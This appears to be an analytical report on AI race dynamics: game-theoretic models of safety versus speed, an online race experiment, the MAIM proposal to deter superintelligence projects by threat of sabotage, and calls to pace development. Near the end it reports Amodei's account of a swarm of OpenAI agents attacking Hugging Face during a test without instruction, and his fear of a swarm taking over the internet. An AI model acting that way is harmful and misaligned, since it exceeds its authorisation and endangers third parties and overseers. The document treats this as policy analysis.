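The prisoner's dilemma that Brekelmans described at A Coruña gives each side only two options, to hold back or not. AI developers also have to decide how much testing to do, how fast to go and when to stop. Researchers have built mathematical models of these decisions, mostly those made by companies, and have tested one version of the race in an experiment with volunteers. Most of the models imply that rivalry makes developers take more risks. The models differ on whether developers become more careful when they can see what their rivals are doing.

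### How much safety a leader can afford

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

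A team's own success is worth 1 to it, and a disaster is worth 0 whoever causes it. A rival's success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. The team does not care who wins if *e* is 0, and a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows how capable the other is, and the leader is ahead by *d*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the other team can win only by choosing a safety level below *s* − *d*. It has two options:

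- It can let the leader win. This is worth *s*(1 − *e*), the chance that the leader's AI works times the value of a rival's success.
- It can overtake the leader. This is worth just under *s* − *d*, the chance that its own AI then works.

Overtaking pays if *s* − *d* > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *d*/*e*. So the leader can afford a safety level of *d*/*e*, or complete safety if *d*/*e* is 1 or more. If it is any more careful than that, the other team will cut its own precautions and win. With a lead of 0.2, the results are:

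| Enmity | Safety the leader can afford | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% |

With enmity at 0.5, for example, a leader that chose a safety level of 0.6 would lose, because the other team would get almost 0.4 by overtaking it and only 0.3 (0.6 × 0.5) by letting it win. If the leader chose 0.4, both options would be worth about 0.2, so the other team would gain nothing by taking the extra risk.

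Aschenbrenner's claim that a lead gives a country room for safety holds in this model, as long as enmity stays the same. But one policy can change both the lead and enmity. If chip controls doubled the American lead from 0.2 to 0.4 and also doubled enmity from 0.5 to 1, the United States would still have room for a safety level of only 0.4.

### Why it can be worse to know more

An *equilibrium* is a set of choices in which nobody can do better by changing only their own. Armstrong and colleagues worked out the equilibrium under three assumptions about what the teams know. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and some maximum, and a high maximum means that skill matters more than cutting corners. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

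| | Teams know nobody's capability, even their own | Each team knows only its own | Each team knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Enmity 1, capability up to 2** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **Enmity 0.2, capability up to 0.5** | 0% | 72% | 35% |

A team that knows nothing about capabilities gains little from a small cut in safety. The cut slightly improves its chance of winning, but makes its AI more dangerous in every case where it would have won anyway. A team that knows it is just behind can be sure the same cut will put it ahead. The leader knows this too, so it has to cut its own precautions first. Races where one team is far ahead are still safe, so the entire 42% risk comes from close ones.

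In the second row, the teams are safer when they know both capabilities than when each knows only its own. When enmity is this low, a leader is completely safe with an advantage of only 0.2, provided it knows it has that advantage. A team that knows only that its own capability is low will cut its precautions heavily, in case its rival's is about as low.

In 2013 it was fairly realistic to assume that a team would not know its own capability, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work. Developers now test their models constantly and compare the results with their competitors', so the real contest has moved towards the riskier end of the first row.

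### More competitors

Extra competitors usually make this race more dangerous. If the teams know nothing about capabilities, enmity is 1 and the maximum capability is 2, two teams will both choose complete safety, but four teams will each choose a safety level of 0.5. With four teams, each is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by making its own AI riskier.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reached a similar conclusion about companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more companies, a larger share goes into speed. Above a certain number of companies, all of them keep racing even though each expects AGI to leave it worse off.

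A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose that winning is worth 100 to a company, a disaster is worth −1,000, and there is a 20% chance of disaster whoever wins. Winning then has an expected value of 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 1,000 = −120, so a company with no rivals would not try. But if others are racing anyway, a company that stays out can expect −200, which is worse than winning, because it still suffers from any disaster and has no chance of the prize. The Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the researchers work, suggests that this helps to explain why some company leaders warn about AI and call for regulation while investing billions in building it.

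The model also gives a reason to be careful about limiting computing power. Giving every company more resources always brings AGI sooner. If there are many companies, it also makes AGI more dangerous, but if there are few, each can devote more to safety and the danger falls. This result may not apply to American chip controls, which restrict one competitor rather than all of them, but it suggests that a rival short of chips might cut back on safety work before it slows development.

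### When would rivals stop?

In these models each developer chooses once and cannot react to the others. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) begins with an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. An interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and he said, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh ask how far two such companies would go before they stopped.

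In their model, each company advances its technology at a constant speed until it stops permanently. A company's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. As the leading company advances, it may set off a disaster that permanently ends both companies' profits. The chance of this per unit of time, called the *hazard*, depends only on the leader's level of technology and disappears once both companies have stopped, as if the disaster would occur at some unknown level of technology.

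A company continues development only while the proportional increase in its future profits from going a little further, with its rival standing still, exceeds the hazard, which is the chance that this step causes a disaster. For example, if another month of development would permanently raise profits by 3%, the company would continue if that month carried a 2% chance of disaster but stop if it carried a 4% chance.

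This condition sets a lower and an upper limit on how far the technology goes. The lower limit is where a company would stop if its rival had never started. The upper limit is where a company would stop if it were level with its rival and wrongly believed that the rival was about to stop. As long as each company can see immediately when the other stops, neither will go beyond the upper limit, because a company that stops there knows that its rival will notice and then have no reason to continue.

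The gap between the limits can be wide. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, two companies with perfect information and no mistrust of each other compete for shares of a growing market, and the hazard rises as they advance. If the market always splits evenly, both limits are at a technology level of about 1.0, and the chance of disaster on the way there is 22%. If the more advanced company takes a larger share, the lower limit is about 1.9, with a 44% chance of disaster on the way, and the upper limit is about 3.5, with a 78% chance.

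The result depends on the danger ending when development stops. If a powerful AI system stays dangerous for as long as it exists, a company that stops developing it is still exposed to the hazard it has already created. The company will then stop only if continuing would make the hazard grow fast enough. If the hazard is severe but constant, the company will continue, because it already expects disaster and has little left to lose.

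### Late news and low trust

Next, suppose that a company learns of its rival's stop only after a delay. If the delay is too long, there is an equilibrium in which both race until disaster strikes, because a company that stopped alone would fall behind for a long time before its rival responded, though there are still equilibria in which both stop. If the delay is shorter, the companies always stop eventually, but each prefers to stop second, so they go past the upper limit while waiting for each other. They overshoot less as the delay gets shorter.

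Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with a very dangerous technology, for which each year of further development carries a 63% chance of disaster (taking their unit of time as a year). Measured in years of current profit, the outcomes for a company are worth:

| Outcome | Value |
|---|---|
| Both stop now | 10 |
| Both race until disaster | 1.2 |
| It stops now and its rival never does | 0.7 |

This is a stag hunt, in which the companies gain a lot if they stop together and a company that stops alone loses a little. If both companies were certain to behave sensibly, they could get stuck in a race only if news took more than 15 years on average to arrive.

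Trust matters because a company may suspect that its rival will never stop racing. Call a company sensible if it would stop in some circumstances. If news takes two years on average and each company puts the chance that its rival is sensible below about 9%, both race until disaster in every equilibrium, even if both are sensible. Between 9% and 17%, they may stop together or race for ever. Above 17%, racing for ever becomes less likely as trust grows. These thresholds are low only because racing is so deadly in the example that even a small chance of stopping together is worth taking a risk for.

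When trust is low, faster news of whether a rival has stopped can make companies less likely to stop. Suppose each company thinks there is an 8% chance that its rival is sensible. If news takes more than about 2.3 years, they can still agree to stop on a certain date, because continuing until the other's stop is confirmed would be too dangerous. If news takes one year, waiting for confirmation is safer, so both companies prefer to wait and neither stops. Stopping first and relying on the rival to follow becomes worthwhile only when news takes less than about seven months.

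Talk of a race that one side must win probably lowers this kind of trust. A Chinese official who reads Trump's "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" has some reason to think the United States would not stop under any circumstances, and an American official who believes China is set on world domination has some reason to think the same of China.

### Slowing down instead of stopping

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change speed whenever they like, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed), because a company that pauses can usually start again. Safety research advances at a constant speed between 0 and 1. The leading company's AI creates a hazard only while it is above the level that safety research can handle, so the hazard remains during a pause until safety research catches up. In this model, pacing means that both companies advance at exactly the speed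 of safety research.

Let *g* be the speed of safety research and *r* the discount rate, the rate at which the companies value later profits less. A company's own progress raises its profits at a rate α and its rival's progress lowers them at a rate β, so when both race their profits grow at α − β. If the hazard above the safe level is a constant λ, the two joint outcomes are worth, in years of current profit:

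pacing for ever = 1 / (*r* − *g*(α − β))

racing until disaster = 1 / (*r* − (α − β) + λ)

Suppose safety research advances at 0.5, joint profit growth is 0.1 and the discount rate is 0.15. Pacing is then worth 1 / (0.15 − 0.05) = 10. Racing is worth 1 / (0.05 + 0.02) = 14.3 if the hazard is 0.02, and 1 / (0.05 + 0.10) = 6.7 if it is 0.10. The companies would therefore prefer to race together if the hazard is below 0.05 and to pace together if it is above 0.05.

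This compares only joint outcomes. An equilibrium also requires that neither company can gain by departing from its strategy alone, and to test that we need α and β separately. Suppose α is 0.3 and β is 0.2. When both companies race instead of pacing, their profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(α − β) = 0.05. When a leading company does so on its own, against a rival that is racing anyway, its profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)α = 0.15. It gains more because it ignores the losses that its progress causes its rival. These two numbers divide the possibilities into three regions:

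| Hazard in the example | What can happen |
|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | Racing is an equilibrium; pacing for ever is not |
| From 0.05 to 0.15 | Racing and pacing are both equilibria |
| Above 0.15 | Pacing is an equilibrium; racing in all circumstances is not |

A hazard of 0.10 falls in the middle region. Both companies would rather have 10 than 6.7, yet they can get stuck racing, because a company that slows down alone gets a short period of safety and loses its lead. A company will slow down only if it expects its rival to do the same once the rival has caught up.

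The width of the middle region is (1 − *g*)β, so the more a rival's progress hurts, the wider the range of hazards in which the companies can be trapped. Faster safety research narrows this range. If safety research advanced at 0.8, the limits would fall to 0.02 and 0.06, and a hazard of 0.10 would be high enough to rule out the strategy of always racing.

Companies also have internal models that outsiders cannot see. Suppose a new model becomes visible, and starts to earn money and create danger, only after a delay. A company can then break a pacing agreement and build a lead before its rival notices. In the example with a hazard of 0.10, Fudenberg and Koh's formula implies that pacing can last with a delay of up to about 5.8 years. With a hazard of 0.06, only slightly above the break-even point, the limit is about one year. This is a reason to let an independent evaluator watch development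 inside the companies, so that a sprint becomes visible before the new model is released.

### An experiment with volunteers

Companies and governments may not behave like the calculating players in these models. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which people recruited online played a race for money. Each player represented a company and competed against one other. In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player with the most steps won 100 points, worth £2.

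A winner could also suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In a race of average length, two players who always chose Safe would earn about 59 points each. Two who always chose Unsafe could expect about 61 points each at a maximum risk of 10%, 27 at 60% and 7 at 90%. Even at 90%, players had a strong incentive to choose Unsafe occasionally. Against an opponent who always chose Safe, a single Unsafe round was enough to win, and in a nine-round race it carried only a 10% risk of a setback.

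Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance their predictions that players would choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that players' general attitude to risk, measured with a choice of gambles, would predict how they played. The data supported neither prediction. Among the 338 players in the main analysis, the share of Unsafe choices was 56% in both groups.

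In the 10% group, which was added later, the share was 64%. The difference is statistically significant in a simple comparison, but about 69% of the players in the 10% group were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% group. In the regressions, which controlled for nationality and how the race had gone so far, the maximum risk had no significant effect.

In analyses that Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned, the best predictor of an Unsafe choice was the rival's previous choice. If a player had just chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 80% higher when the rival had chosen Unsafe. This effect appeared in every version of the analysis that included the rival's previous choice.

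The evidence that falling behind made players less careful is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Each step a player was behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by roughly a third, but only after a round in which both had chosen Safe. The effect was statistically significant in just one version of the analysis, and only narrowly. Someone who tests enough combinations of previous choices and race positions can expect to find one such result by chance.

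Fernández Domingos and Han used an evolutionary model, in which people tend to switch to strategies that have earned others more, to explain why players copied each other. Han and other colleagues have used such models since 2020 to study when unsafe development spreads, but those models often left out players who start with Unsafe and then copy their rival. The new model has four strategies: always Safe, always Unsafe, and two that copy the rival after the first round, one starting with Safe and the other with Unsafe. When players learn reliably from success, always choosing Unsafe does best at a maximum risk of 10%, starting with Unsafe and then copying does best at 60%, and starting with Safe and then copying does best at 90%. But the version that best fits the data contains so much random behaviour that success hardly affects which strategies spread, so although it is consistent with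 what the players did, it isn't strong evidence for why they did it.

### Why the models disagree about transparency

"Transparency" refers to several kinds of information here, and rivals have different opportunities to use them.

| | What a rival can see | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | How capable each team is, before a single choice of safety | Usually more danger, because a team close behind knows that a small cut will win |
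| Fudenberg and Koh on stopping | That the other company has stopped | Usually less danger, but at low trust faster news can tempt both to wait |
| Fudenberg and Koh on pacing | The other company's progress | Less danger, because a secret sprint gains less |
| Fernández Domingos and Han | Every choice, the score and the risks | Players often copied unsafe choices; no group had less information to compare |

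A team that learns who is ahead can work out how much safety it must give up to win, while one that learns its rivals are showing restraint knows it can be careful too without losing. In the older model, a team chooses once and can use what it learns only to compete, whereas in the later models a company can change its speed to reward a careful rival or punish a reckless one. Real developers make new decisions all the time, so the later models are probably the better guide to monitoring an agreement. The older one may be a better guide to a period without any agreement, when each new test result can lead the company in second place to believe it could still win.

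Inspectors cannot always separate the two kinds of information. If they count the chips in a data centre to check that its owner has slowed down, they also learn how quickly the owner could speed up again. They could reduce the problem by reporting only whether a country has stayed within an agreed limit. An incident channel like the one between Washington and Beijing reveals less than either method, because a warning about one accident gives the other side little information about the sender's speed or intentions.

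### From companies to states

Both papers by Fudenberg and Koh mention in a footnote that their results may apply to competition between the United States and China. The mathematics would be the same, but several of the assumptions fit states badly.

A company that loses a race loses profits, and its owners can invest elsewhere, but a government may fear losing its independence. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* treats losing as so terrible that a disaster which would hurt both sides equally drops out of the comparison between winning and losing. Leaving the disaster out goes too far if a state's own haste makes it more likely, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model. But governments could feel more enmity than that model allows. It leaves out enmity above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to its rival's success, a preference some people voiced during the Cold War.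 In the pacing model, a greater fear of the rival means a larger β, which makes it easier for both sides to get stuck in a race.

The models also treat each competitor as a single decision-maker, but American companies choose their own safety levels while racing one another. A two-player model of the United States and China therefore leaves out competitors, and more competitors usually make a race more dangerous.

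Governments also change, and leaders often care most about the next few years. In the pacing model, this impatience makes pacing harder to sustain if the hazard starts at zero and rises steadily as AI gets further ahead of safety research. If the discount rate is 0.30 instead of 0.15 and the other numbers in the example stay the same, the hazard must rise slightly more than twice as steeply before pacing can be an equilibrium. An impatient government gives less weight to dangers that appear late in a race, even if it understands them perfectly.

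The competitors in the models know the hazard, but real governments can only guess at it. Suppose one government believes the hazard is 0.02 and the other believes it is 0.10. By the earlier arithmetic, the first values racing together at 14.3 and pacing together at 10, so it will refuse to pace however much it trusts the other. Monitoring would not help, because it would not settle their disagreement about how dangerous AI is. Shared research on the danger might help, but it could also persuade both governments that racing is safer than they had thought.

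States have options that the models leave out. They can offer chips or trade in return for restraint, sign treaties, steal a rival's AI models or attack its data centres. Some of these would make cooperation easier and others much harder, but all of them let a government try to change its rival's speed as well as choose its own.

The experiment resembles relations between states even less. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so nobody had to worry about a disaster caused by someone else, and players could lose at most a few pounds. Officials also have advisers, intelligence reports and months to think. Still, many players answered an unsafe choice with one of their own, and governments have often done the same with weapons.

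## The proposal to deter a bid for superintelligence by threat of sabotage

A government that cannot persuade a rival to slow down might try to slow it by force. The models of racing do not include this option. A state makes a *preventive attack* to weaken a rival before an expected threat arrives. *Against racing to AGI* includes preventive war among the dangers of a race, because a state that expects a rival to gain a decisive lead has a reason to strike first.

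*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that this danger could be a source of stability, because no state would dare to attempt a project aimed at sole control of superintelligence if it expected rivals to disable it. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear stand-off in which neither superpower could attack without suffering devastation in return. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang was then running the data company Scale AI.

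### How the threat is supposed to work

According to the proposal, a state that builds a superintelligence may be able to dominate every other state if it keeps control of the AI, and may endanger everyone if it loses control. Other states therefore have reason to stop the project before it succeeds. They also have the means, because frontier development depends on huge data centres that are hard to hide, and security at most laboratories is weak. A government that understands this should expect other states to stop its project, and so should not begin it.

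States that cannot hope to win the race have the same motive. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a short version of the argument, gives the example of Vladimir Putin, who has little chance of getting the technology first.

The response would come in steps, from espionage to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres and finally hostilities that reach beyond AI. Each step gives the rival a chance to back down before the next. Hendrycks and colleagues set several conditions for keeping this stable:

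- Each side should know the other's ladder of responses in advance.
- States should build large data centres in remote places, so that an attack would kill few people.
- They should not harden their projects so heavily that only a drastic attack could stop them.
- Inspections or other transparency measures should help rivals tell a dangerous project from a data centre that runs ordinary consumer services.

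The proposal combines the threat with nonproliferation, which means keeping advanced chips and dangerous AI capabilities away from terrorists and other rogue actors, and with competitiveness, which means making sure a state does not fall far behind. These two policies can conflict. If chip controls widen the gap between the United States and China, they give China more reason to sabotage American projects.

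Hendrycks and colleagues deny that they are advocating attacks. Wildeford and Delaney complain in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that it is unclear whether MAIM is a prediction or a recommendation. It seems to be both. On this view, states already have the motive and means for sabotage, and they should keep themselves vulnerable to it because the alternative is worse.

### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

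| | Nuclear deterrence | Deterrence by sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| **What triggers a response** | A nuclear attack | A project that might lead to dominance |
| **Can a rival see it?** | Radar and satellites detect missile launches | Satellites can find data centres, but not what the models in them can do |
| **Why believe the threat?** | Each side can still retaliate after an attack | A state must act first and risk retaliation |
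| **How long does the damage last?** | Nobody can undo it | The owner may rebuild or move the project |

MAD lets each side keep its weapons as long as it does not use them, but MAIM calls for action before the dangerous technology exists. Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research organisation, says this reverses the logic of MAD. His *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that nuclear peace held because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM makes a first strike the main instrument of policy.

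Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, accept the difference but do not think it matters. They argue that a threat to stop a project does not require forces that can survive an attack, and that it can deter even if nobody could prove who carried out the sabotage. MAIM also has to last only a few years, until states can set up something easier to verify. They see American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme as a closer comparison. That comparison is now a weaker argument for stability, because the United States and Israel went to war with Iran five months after they made it, whatever part the nuclear programme played in the decision.

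### Seeing a violation

Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that chips and data centres are poor measures of a rival's progress, because progress also depends on better algorithms, model designs and uses of data. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, having spent much less than American developers, senior officials in Washington said they were surprised. Spies would have to watch a dozen or more American laboratories, and a breakthrough might come faster than they could report it. Espionage also creates tension, because an agent who can measure a rival's progress may be able to steal the technology.

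Mistakes could be common even with good intelligence. Suppose that in any year there is a 2% chance that a rival is making a real bid for dominance. Spies detect a real bid 90% of the time, and raise a false alarm in 5% of the years without one. The chance that an alarm is genuine is then

0.02 × 0.9 / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.05) = 27%

Now suppose that missing a real bid would be ten times as bad as carrying out a strike, and that strikes always work. To minimize its expected losses, a state will strike whenever it thinks a real bid is more than 10% likely. It will therefore strike after every alarm, and almost three-quarters of its strikes will hit a harmless project.

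Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that their proposals for inspections would improve visibility. They are right that rivals would fear each other even without MAIM. But under MAIM, governments would also prepare to act on that fear, and let their rivals know it, before the inspections are in place.

### The red line

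The clearest red line Hendrycks and colleagues propose is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human involvement and each generation designs the next. This could turn a lead of a few months into an enormous one. Hendrycks has described it as thousands of AIs doing fully automated research. He expects it to take months and to be visible to rivals.

Critics doubt that anyone could tell when a project had crossed this line. Wildeford and Delaney call this a "salami slicing" problem, because a developer can approach the line in steps that are each too small to justify an attack. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute that favours halting frontier development, adds that a model trained to write better software will usually also be better at AI research. Developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will do, and may find new abilities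 after training ends. A rival that waited to confirm full automation might have very little time left to respond.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that in most projections a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence. They also deny that deterrence needs an exact threshold. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never specified how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that a threat to strike at "AGI" would be too vague, and want governments to refine their warnings through regular talks.

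The power-grid comparison is of limited help. An attack that causes a blackout is sudden and hostile, and a government can decide afterwards whether it was bad enough to punish, but the automation of AI research is gradual and companies hope to make money from it. AI already does much of the programming at leading laboratories, and neither the US nor the Chinese government has publicly treated that as a step towards a red line.

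### Would a state carry out the threat?

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argued early on that the threat was not credible. Mazarr later summarized the argument as being that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, and that neither was likely to have intelligence good enough to justify starting a war. The three warned that the result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

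A state that threatens sabotage can itself be deterred. Wildeford and Delaney note that the American nuclear posture review of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a very damaging cyberattack. A Chinese leader might prefer the risk of future American dominance to the risk of nuclear war now. Most people also regard training an AI model as normal business, and would be outraged by a missile strike on a data centre.

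Hendrycks and Khoja expect that attitude to change as governments come to understand superintelligence, and they note that MAD would also have sounded absurd in 1930. They argue that seeking total dominance could count as an act of war, which would make sabotage self-defence. They add that intelligence agencies need little encouragement to spy on rival laboratories and prepare to disrupt them. That makes the lower steps of the ladder believable, but it adds much less credibility to the upper steps, where a president would have to approve an attack on another nuclear power.

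China may not want to sabotage American projects. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller suggests that Beijing might be content to let the Americans get to AGI first, copy their work and put it to better use. In that case, sabotage would damage the research China hoped to copy. James Fearon argues in the same volume that AGI would not let a country safely disarm a nuclear power, partly because nobody could test such an attack in advance and the defender could use decoys or deliver its weapons in other ways. If leaders agree with him, they have less to fear from losing the race and less reason to risk war over it. But Mueller points out that stability depends on what leaders believe, and a false belief in a decisive lead could still start a war.

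### How long a strike would work

Sabotage may only delay a project. Developers can restore a saved version of a model, repair machines, or move the work elsewhere. According to MIRI, even Stuxnet, the well-known cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, players representing the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed progress on both sides without stopping it.

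A delay may be too weak a threat when the prize is so large. Suppose that sole control of superintelligence is worth 100 to a state, and that trying and failing would leave it 5 worse off than not trying. Even if sabotage succeeds nine times out of ten, an attempt is worth

0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 5 = 5.5

so the state goes ahead. Sabotage would have to succeed more than 95% of the time to deter it. The rival could instead threaten targets outside the project. If that raised the loss from failure to 20, the attempt would be worth 10 − 18 = −8, and the state would hold back. But this replaces a threat to block the project with a threat to punish the country, which MIRI considers much more likely to escalate. Caution could help, since leaders who hate large losses may refuse a gamble that looks good on average.

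Rehman and colleagues also argue that a state which gives up its project to avoid sabotage loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful without stopping a determined state. The threat would make the riskiest methods less attractive and force the state to divert money from research to protection. If the state went ahead anyway, others would know its intentions. This is more modest than the original claim that "no power dares attempt an outright grab for strategic monopoly".

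Sabotage could still have some value if it slowed both sides about equally, because safety researchers would gain time, as they would under an agreed limit on the speed of development. But the two governments would get that time through repeated hostile acts, any of which could go wrong.

### The strikes on Gulf data centres

Iran has already attacked large data centres. On 1 March 2026, the day after the American and Israeli campaign against it began, it launched drones at American-owned sites in the Gulf. In September, *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reported that Amazon data centres in the UAE and Bahrain were still offline. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, then announced that it could not restore one of its three UAE zones. A zone is a group of data centres meant to fail independently of other zones. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers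 Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reported that the Bahrain region was effectively offline after damage to several zones. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026) reported that some customers in both countries permanently lost data.

In July Iran's Revolutionary Guards also claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main Bahrain site with cruise missiles (TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026)). The long outage in Bahrain does not confirm the claim, because drones had already damaged Amazon's sites there in March.

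The attacks support Hendrycks and colleagues' claim that data centres are vulnerable, since a country far weaker than the United States put expensive ones out of action for more than six months. The attacks also support the critics, because AWS customers moved their work to other regions. A developer with copies of its model elsewhere could do the same if it had enough spare chips. That might be harder for a frontier project than for a bank, since few places have as many chips as a frontier project needs.

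OpenAI had planned to take a fifth of Abu Dhabi's 5-gigawatt campus but had not signed a lease by September. The attacks may have contributed to the delay. The Gulf's plans continued, however, and the UAE received its first shipment of Nvidia chips in May, two months after the first strikes.

The episode is weaker evidence about escalation. Iran was retaliating in a war that had already begun, and nothing suggests it was trying to stop a bid for superintelligence. Mueller had warned that AI sites could become targets in wars over other matters, which is what happened. The episode doesn't show how the United States would respond to a peacetime attack on a data centre in Virginia. But customers with no part in an AI race lost data, which shows why Hendrycks and colleagues want to separate dangerous projects from ordinary services.

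### Agreement or concealment

A threat of sabotage is a bargaining instrument, because its purpose is to change what another state does. Hendrycks and Khoja hope it will lead to agreements. They doubt that wary rivals would accept a voluntary halt unless each could detect cheating and stop it. The threat would give states a way to stop cheating. It would also give them a reason to accept inspections, because inspections would reduce the chance of a mistaken attack. Fudenberg and Koh note that a scenario by the AI Futures Project (2026) similarly relies on threats against data centres to sustain cooperation between the United States and China.

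MIRI finds this circular because a state needs inspections to know when a rival has crossed the line, but is supposed to obtain them by threatening to respond when the rival crosses it. The state could avoid this problem by threatening other targets until the rival let inspectors in, but that would look a lot like blackmail.

Inspections also create a commitment problem. A state will open its data centres only if it believes that doing so will keep them safe, but a rival could later use what its inspectors learned to plan an attack. Equal exposure might reassure both sides, but Arnold thinks American laboratories are currently easier to spy on than Chinese ones.

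A threatened state could also respond by making its project harder to find or destroy. Wildeford and Delaney say the United States has a real option to do this and promise massive retaliation for any attack, which they call risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear red lines. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if states hardened their projects against lesser forms of sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, and the situation would be dangerously unstable.

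AI development is hard to conceal as long as frontier models need enormous data centres. Concealment would become easier if developers learned to train them with fewer chips or across many small sites. The threat of sabotage therefore gives the most leverage early, when governments are least frightened of superintelligence and least likely to make the threat. Later they may be frightened enough to threaten one another but no longer able to find the right targets. If the threat leads developers to hide their work, it will also make agreements harder to keep, as the pacing model implies.

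Some analysts want AI projects to be harder to attack. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI development, while dispersing and protecting their own. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends resilience and ways to counter a rival's new AI-enabled weapons. It does not try to slow AI down.

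The disagreement depends largely on how suddenly superintelligence would arrive. Mazarr expects it to develop gradually and unevenly across fields, so that no single moment gives one country control. If so, a protected data centre threatens nobody, and protecting it removes the temptation to strike. But if AI that builds better AI could produce an overwhelming lead within months, protecting the data centre would deprive rivals of their last chance to prevent that lead. This is again the security dilemma, because an outsider could not tell whether the owner feared an attack or was preparing to dominate.

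MIRI would move the red line much earlier, to the making of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Outsiders could monitor these more easily than a model's abilities, and would have more time to respond. But a line there would prevent all frontier development, including projects that nobody intended as a bid for dominance, and would delay the benefits of advanced AI for everyone.

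## Proposals to slow AI development jointly

States can also bargain with restraint, with one government offering to develop AI more slowly if its rival does the same, ideally without either having to threaten the other's data centres. In March 2023 more than 30,000 people signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, but development continued. In January 2026 the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, supported a universal pause in principle at Davos. By late September, Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had backed a call by Amodei to slow down.

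### What the proposals ask of governments

The mildest request came from employees of frontier AI companies, in the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026). They warned that automated AI research could make progress too fast for people to understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing AI progress, because competition makes it hard for any company or country to slow down alone. They did not ask for a slowdown itself. Leicht and Singer (2026) report in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that nearly 1,400 employees had signed by mid-September. One of them was OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

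In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asked for more and gave two reasons. AI had been speeding up the work of building its successors since about the summer, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face during a test without being told to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

His plan has three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has, as banks sometimes do with supervisors, so the evaluators could check its safety practices and report incidents. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of development. Governments would have to help, because competitors who agree to hold back may break antitrust law. Third, the United States and other democracies would seek an agreement with authoritarian governments,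 to the extent that they could verify it.

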